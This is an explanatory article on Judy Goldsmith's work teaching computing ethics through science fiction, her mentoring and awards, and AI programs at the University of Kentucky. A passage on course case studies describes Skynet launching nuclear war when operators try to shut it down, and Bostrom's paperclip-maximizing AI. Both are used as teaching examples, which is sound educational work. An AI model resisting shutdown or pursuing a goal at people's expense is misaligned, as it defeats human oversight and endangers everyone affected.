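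Two of the guide's three cases come from movies. In *Robot & Frank*, a care robot looks after Frank, a retired jewel thief with dementia. The robot's top priority is Frank's health, and it helps him rob his neighbors because planning a robbery keeps him mentally and physically active. In deontological terms, the robot follows one duty and ignores its duties to everyone else. According to virtue ethics, it lacks practical wisdom and may even misunderstand its own task, because it protects Frank's body at the expense of his character. A utilitarian can point out that everyone is worse off in a society where people have to guard against theft.

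The third case is about bias in machine learning and uses real events. If police patrol more where they have recorded more crime, they will find more crime there, and the new records will seem to justify the patrols. Burton and colleagues introduced the case with a passage by the researcher Kate Crawford, who called worries about superintelligence a distraction from existing problems such as discrimination. The case lets teachers cover present harms directly, which makes the group's position stronger than a defense of fiction alone.

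The six considered the "singularity", a point at which AI would far surpass human intelligence, to be a low-probability problem with extremely high stakes. They did not estimate the probability and gave little argument that it was low, and they were writing in 2017, before the rapid progress of large language models. Their other movie case was Skynet, the military AI in *Terminator 2* that starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. They thought the main mistake was giving the system control of nuclear weapons when nobody could predict what it would do in untested circumstances. They considered its intelligence less of a problem, and wrote that its problem-solving ability was not far beyond that of AI in 2017.

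Goldsmith also included such risks in her 2017 talk *What's Hot in AI & Ethics*, along with topics such as employment. She listed Skynet as an example of intentional harm. Her example of "inadvertent evil" was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI that destroys everything people value in order to make paperclips.

### The textbook

Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei turned the course into a textbook, *Computing and Technology Ethics: Engaging Through Science Fiction*, which MIT Press published in 2023. Their two co-authors were Cory Siler, then a doctoral student at Kentucky, and Sara-Jo Swiatek, who has a doctorate in ethics. In AIhub's interview with the five, *Computing and Technology Ethics* (2023), they described its main chapters:

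- Ethical frameworks, including communitarianism and feminist ethics as well as the three theories above
- Managing knowledge, including what data are and how bias enters automated systems
- Personhood and privacy
- Technology and society, including care, labor and public discourse
- Professional ethics

The book also contains twelve science fiction stories by contemporary authors such as Ken Liu, Elizabeth Bear and Rebecca Roanhorse. Each has a story frame, which contains an introduction and questions that connect the characters' choices to ethical theories. Story points in the main chapters show where a story is relevant to the ideas under discussion. For example, Liu's "Here-and-Now" is about an app that pays people to fulfill anonymous requests for information, so it is useful for discussing privacy and who benefits from a technology.

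In *Experience Report*, a paper about teaching with the book, Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) explained why they used fiction instead of real cases. They argued that a case study usually states the ethical problem, so students miss the difficult step of noticing it. In a good story, as in life, the problem comes up while people are busy with something else. Characters also have personalities and interests, unlike the featureless people in many case studies.

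This is a good argument against short, tidy case studies, but a weaker one against detailed accounts of real events, which can be as messy as fiction. Fiction writers also decide what to show, and they can invent a dilemma by ruling out the sensible options. With real cases, students can check what happened. The textbook acknowledges that case studies have a place and points readers to many of them.

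Another worry is that computer scientists have no training in teaching ethics or literature. The authors wrote guides to help instructors lead discussions of the stories. At SIGCSE, the main American conference on computer science education, the 2023 workshop *Teaching Computer Science Ethics Using Science Fiction* let instructors practice with stories and plan a syllabus. Goldsmith also helped found SIGCSE Reads, which brings teachers together at the conference to discuss fiction. Other educators have designed smaller units, such as the modules in *Science Fiction as an Entry Point for Ethical Frameworks*, which fit into one class of 50 to 75 minutes and come with resources for teachers who want to study ethical theory. These efforts help instructors prepare, but a workshop can't replace years of study, and Goldsmith's own solution was to work with Burton.

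### Evidence from classrooms

The 2026 *Experience Report* covers courses at six universities.

| University | Course | Students | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Chicago | Required ethics course | Up to 30 per section | About 75% reported more empathy or compassion |
| Kentucky | Elective ethics course | Grew from 45 to 115 | Many enjoyed the stories, but many skipped the chapters |
| Tulane | Two weeks of a general course | 150 | 4.6 out of 5 for how well the materials helped them learn |
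| Michigan–Flint | Required ethics course | 35 | No rating given |
| Carleton | Elective ethics course | Over 60 | 4.73 out of 5 on average |
| Simmons | First-year writing course | 15–20 | Mixed views of the stories, but strong support for student-led discussions |

Most students seem to have enjoyed these courses, but some in Chicago found the reading too difficult, and a few said the course was too much like an English class. At Simmons, some wanted a system to tell them what was right or wrong, and were frustrated when a story seemed to contrive a moral gray area. The instructor at Michigan–Flint wanted more warnings about graphic scenes, which could harm students who had experienced similar trauma.

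There is much less evidence that the courses changed how students reason or behave. Burton and colleagues report no test of ethical reasoning before and after a course, no comparison with a class that used case studies, and no follow-up of graduates. The 75% figure comes from final reflections and course evaluations, where students may write what they think the instructor wants to read. The evaluation isn't independent, since the instructors wrote it and three of them are authors of the textbook.

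The report also cites two studies by Diane Horton and colleagues on adding ethics modules to computer science courses. The 2022 study found that modules improved ethical reasoning, and the 2023 study found that more exposure was not always better. These results support teaching ethics, but they don't show that fiction works better than other materials.

Evidence from the first version of Goldsmith's ethics course has similar limits. Of its 29 students, 22 filled out evaluations, giving the course an average of 3.9 out of 4 for overall value and 3.7 for learning to respect viewpoints different from their own. Burton and her co-authors, who reported these results in 2015, cautioned that the sample was small and asked for results from other instructors and institutions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later published a favorable summary of their paper but did not test the approach.

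A better test would give students an unfamiliar situation at the beginning and end of a course and ask them to identify the ethical problems and the people affected. Graders who did not know which course each student took could then compare classes that used stories with classes that used real cases.

### A proposal for international regulation

Goldsmith has also written about AI regulation. In "Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution" (2018), she and the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi argued that countries need to coordinate their rules because AI's effects cross borders. They proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, where governments would discuss policy and set international standards with advice from experts in several fields. A longer version appeared in *Government Information Quarterly* in 2022. The closest match to their discussion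 forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025 along with an independent scientific panel to assess the evidence. Neither has the power to set standards. That work is still divided among other bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes voluntary technical standards, and the OECD, which has nonbinding principles. The Council of Europe has a binding treaty on AI, but it applies only to the parties that ratify it.

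## Mentoring, honors and AI education at Kentucky

Goldsmith's AI course introduced students to research whether or not they planned to become researchers, and her mentoring doesn't assume that they do either. Many of the students she meets at Kentucky have worked to pay for college or are the first in their family to attend, according to the Computing Research Association's *CRA-E Undergraduate Research Faculty Mentoring Award Winners Announced*, and some don't know why anyone would go to graduate school.

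### How Goldsmith mentors

Goldsmith runs a weekly AI seminar where undergraduates can explore research topics, see how academics work, and learn professional conduct. All students in her AI and ethics courses, including those who will never apply to graduate school, also have research-paper assignments.

She also recruits at other universities in the region, speaking every year to students at schools including Morehead State, Western Kentucky and Northern Kentucky, according to *Dr. Judy Goldsmith Announced as the 2025 Harrold and Notkin Research*, from the National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT). She explains what research involves and where to find money for graduate school. The funding advice may matter most to students who have paid their own way, because they may not know that doctoral programs in computer science usually pay a stipend.

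By 2016 Goldsmith had mentored over 25 undergraduates on research or software projects, and four of her mentees had entered doctoral programs in computer science in the previous ten years. By 2025 more than two dozen students had completed a Ph.D. or master's degree with her at Kentucky, which is a little under one student a year. She also mentors graduate students who have a different formal adviser.

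These numbers are modest next to those of the two people who shared the Computing Research Association's award with her in 2016. In seven years, Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley had inspired 33 undergraduates to pursue graduate study. Marie desJardins at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, had mentored over 70 since 2005, of whom at least 29 went on to graduate programs. But Berkeley probably attracts many undergraduates who are already considering graduate school, and we can't tell from these counts how many students at any of the three universities would have continued anyway.

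Cory Siler, who was Goldsmith's master's student and later co-wrote the ethics textbook, recalls having no research experience when Goldsmith offered a place on a project. Siler first wrote programs to run the experiments. Reviewers rejected the paper several times, and after each rejection Goldsmith encouraged Siler to take a larger part in improving the design and the writing. The paper eventually won an award. Siler says the experience taught persistence and high standards of scientific writing, and that Goldsmith "took me seriously as a collaborator" from the start.

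The leading computer science conferences reject most submissions, but a beginner may take rejection as a sign that they don't belong. Goldsmith used it as a reason to give Siler more responsibility. This takes longer than having the experienced author fix the paper, and it may not suit every student.

Siler wrote this account to recommend Goldsmith for the 2025 NCWIT award. Goldsmith's colleague Brent Harrison also recommended her, and said he tries to follow her example with his own students. People write such letters to help the nominee win, and nobody collects letters from students who were unhappy and left. Siler's letter is still useful because it describes step by step what Goldsmith did, as well as praising her. Many of Goldsmith's mentees are women, LGBTQ+ or disabled. NCWIT reports that some of her students said they would have left computing without her. They are probably sincere,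 though it is hard for anyone to know what they would have done with a different mentor.

### Mentoring awards

Goldsmith has won three national awards for mentoring, each with a different emphasis.

| Award | Year | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor Award, American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | 1997 or 1998 | Mentoring people from underrepresented groups in science and engineering |
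| Undergraduate Research Faculty Mentoring Award, Computing Research Association | 2016 | Mentoring undergraduates, involving them in research and guiding them into research-focused graduate programs |
| Harrold and Notkin Research and Graduate Mentoring Award, NCWIT | 2025 | Outstanding research, graduate mentoring, and service that broadens participation in computing |

Goldsmith's biography and NCWIT date the AAAS award to 1998, but the University of Kentucky's *AAAS Mentor Award* record lists 1997. One may be the award year and the other the year of the ceremony.

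Goldsmith's biography dates her undergraduate mentoring award from the Computing Research Association to 2015. But the association named her among the 2016 winners and called the award "inaugural", so there was no 2015 award. NCWIT correctly lists it under 2016, but also lists a 2015 undergraduate mentoring award from the Association for Computing Machinery. The only undergraduate mentoring award in Goldsmith's biography is the Computing Research Association's, so NCWIT may have counted that award twice, once with the wrong year and organization.

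The 2025 award commemorates Mary Jean Harrold and David Notkin, software engineering researchers known for mentoring. Its service criterion gives special weight to recruiting and retaining women and gender-nonconforming students in graduate programs, according to NCWIT's *Harrold and Notkin Research and Graduate Mentoring Award*. Nominees must work at an NCWIT member institution, and the $10,000 prize goes to the winner's department. NCWIT has chosen one person a year since 2014, which makes Goldsmith the twelfth. The first, Nancy Amato, later chaired the committee that selected Goldsmith for the Computing Research Association's award.

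At Manitoba, Goldsmith advised a vice president on women in science and engineering and helped organize a lecture series for women in computing. At Kentucky, she has served on committees for women's mentoring, women in computer science and diversity in engineering. She has also won teaching awards from her department, her college and the university.

### Professional service and current post

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional societies, made Goldsmith a Senior Member in 2014. Its members elected her to the Executive Council in 2019, and she served one term. She joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2008 and, in 2015, that of *Artificial Intelligence*, where she has also been an associate editor. She chaired the 2015 Algorithmic Decision Theory conference in Lexington and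 was an area chair for AAAI's conference from 2022 to 2024.

Goldsmith also mentored Ph.D. students by co-organizing doctoral consortia at two AI conferences, in 2008 and 2011. At such events, students present unfinished research and get advice from established researchers outside their own university.

As of November 2026, the University of Kentucky directory lists Goldsmith as a professor and the associate chair of computer science. Computer ethics and how to teach it come first among her listed research interests, ahead of complexity, voting and planning. Zongming Fei chairs the department. Harrison, who wrote in support of Goldsmith's award, directs both the AI certificate and the AI degree. Goldsmith and others in the department contributed to both programs.

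### The AI certificate

Goldsmith presented the plan for an undergraduate AI certificate to the university. She argued in *Announcing the proposed Undergraduate AI Certificate* that AI is everywhere, so all citizens should know something about how it works and "what it can do, what it can't do, and what it shouldn't do". The last point is why the plan includes ethics. A course on machine learning can teach students how to predict where crimes will be recorded, but they need other tools to decide whether the police should rely on the predictions.

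The university made a different case when it announced the certificate. *New Artificial Intelligence Certificate now available for UK students* (2024), an article on its news site, UKNow, cited a survey in which 66% of business leaders said they wouldn't hire someone without AI skills. The survey came from Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Goldsmith's argument is more durable because people will need to judge what AI should do even if employers start wanting different skills.

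Her argument also supports a required course. If every citizen needs this knowledge, an optional certificate will miss most of them, and students have to apply and interview for this one. A required course would reach every student, although it would compete with their other required courses.

The certificate opened to undergraduates in every college in spring 2025. It takes 12 credits, made up of one elective and one course in each of three required areas. The University of Kentucky's *AI Certificate* page lists these options for the required areas:

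| Area | Technical option | Options without prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | CS 463G, with programming assignments | CS 263, AI in the World |
| Machine learning | CS 460G, with programming assignments | CS 465, on generative AI |
| Ethics | – | CS 509, Computer Ethics, or ICT 205, on technology policy |

In Goldsmith's draft syllabus for AI in the World, students spend four weeks on the goals, history and basic methods of AI and four on current tools. The next six weeks cover the values built into data, then fairness, ethical theories, law, and AI as part of a "socio-technical system", a technology together with the people and institutions around it. The final weeks are for applications and review. More than a third of this introductory course covers AI's social and moral side, and students take the required ethics course later.

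Her draft for Computer Ethics, the science fiction course, has eight weeks on ethical theories and then covers topics in the same order as her textbook. But students can instead choose the policy course, which covers subjects such as free speech online and intellectual property, so some will earn the certificate without reading any of the stories.

The generative AI course is an ambitious substitute for a machine learning course. It has no prerequisites and covers topics from simple Markov chains to transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Students mostly use and adjust existing tools, so someone who has never programmed can learn what these systems do, but probably not how to build one.

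Goldsmith told UKNow that "we designed this certificate with all undergraduate students in mind", which suggests that she designed it with others. The slides show that she argued publicly for the certificate and presented the draft syllabi, but they don't show who wrote each syllabus.

### The AI degree

The degree is a much larger program but serves far fewer students. The university's trustees approved it on September 12, 2025, according to the Kentucky Kernel's *UK will be first Kentucky university with AI major*. The plan then went to the state's higher education council and the regional accreditor. The first class had 33 students in fall 2026 (Hogsten, 2026, *AI degree sees first full enrollment surge at UK*). Harrison told the local public radio station WEKU that he hopes the program will grow to about 200 students (*Two public Kentucky universities launch artificial intelligence degrees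 this fall*, 2026). Murray State University, also in Kentucky, began its own AI degree the same semester with a couple of students.

Kentucky's degree takes 120 credits and is still mainly a computing degree. Students learn to program first, then study statistics, machine learning and other AI methods. They must also take a course on AI ethics, and instructors are supposed to discuss ethics throughout the program, according to the University of Kentucky's *'AI is the future'*.

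In LEX 18's local television report *UK to be first college in KY to offer Artificial Intelligence*, Harrison said Goldsmith was "very adamant" that students should know about the potential pitfalls of AI, whatever they were doing with it. He was explaining the curriculum to a reporter, with no award at stake, so his comment is better evidence of her influence than a recommendation letter. He credited Fei with pushing the department to create the degree.

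The degree might have included an ethics course without Goldsmith. Harrison has said that his teaching philosophy is to discuss the ethics of every new AI topic, and that many of his colleagues do something similar. He also told WEKU that many people who make decisions about AI don't understand how it works, and that he hoped education would lead to better decisions, which is close to Goldsmith's case for the certificate. By 2026, at least, her view that AI students need ethics was common in the department.

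### Teaching AI beyond computer science

Goldsmith is also one of four leaders of a project to design AI courses for undergraduates in any subject. The others are Fei, Harrison and Shannon Sampson, an associate professor of education. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding it with $1.85 million, shared among Kentucky, Bluegrass Community and Technical College, Berea College and Northeastern Illinois University. Kentucky's part is award 2434181. UKNow's *UK leads national effort to expand AI access for undergrads* (2026) gives five principles for the new courses:

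- Students can start without any programming experience.
- Those who want to understand AI without writing software have a way to do so.
- Ethics and social responsibility are a major part of the curriculum.
- Students apply AI to their own subjects.
- Anyone who wants to go further has a clear route to advanced courses.

Kentucky's existing certificate does well on the first three principles but less well on the fourth, because its seven approved electives are mostly in data science, mathematics and statistics, with some applications to business and engineering. None of the seven is a writing course, although Goldsmith's slides had listed the university's writing department as a source of electives. Harrison can approve other electives. The fifth principle may be the hardest to meet, because a student who wants to go from AI in the World to the technical introduction needs two other computer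 science courses and formal standing in the engineering college.

The partner colleges will test whether the approach works elsewhere. A community college may have no AI specialist and little computing equipment, so the team plans to study how to adapt the courses without large new costs. Each partner can offer a full certificate, a single course, or short modules within existing classes. The team also plans summer camps for high school students and will make its materials public.

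UKNow's March 2026 account describes plans but gives no results on what students learned. One of the linked awards runs until September 30, 2029, according to the grants site FindGrants, which reposted the NSF abstract. The abstract refers to five principles but names only four, leaving out ethics. The omission is probably an oversight, since ethics is on the university's list, but it would be worth checking that the evaluation covers ethics. Enrollment figures alone wouldn't show whether a history major who has taken the courses can tell when an AI system is unreliable or unfair.

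Goldsmith has a smaller role in CATS AI (Commonwealth AI Transdisciplinary Strategy), which coordinates AI work across the university's 17 colleges. She is one of ten members of its AI Education group, which works on curriculum design, classroom tools and faculty training, according to the University of Kentucky's *CATS AI Subcommittees*. Hubie Ballard, a professor of medicine, chairs the group, and Goldsmith is the only member from computer science. Another member, Tama Thé, also from the College of Medicine, began teaching a new course on understanding and using AI in fall 2026, according to WUKY's *UK's first class of students aiming for a bachelor's degree* (2026). Thé expects every student at the university to use AI in some way.
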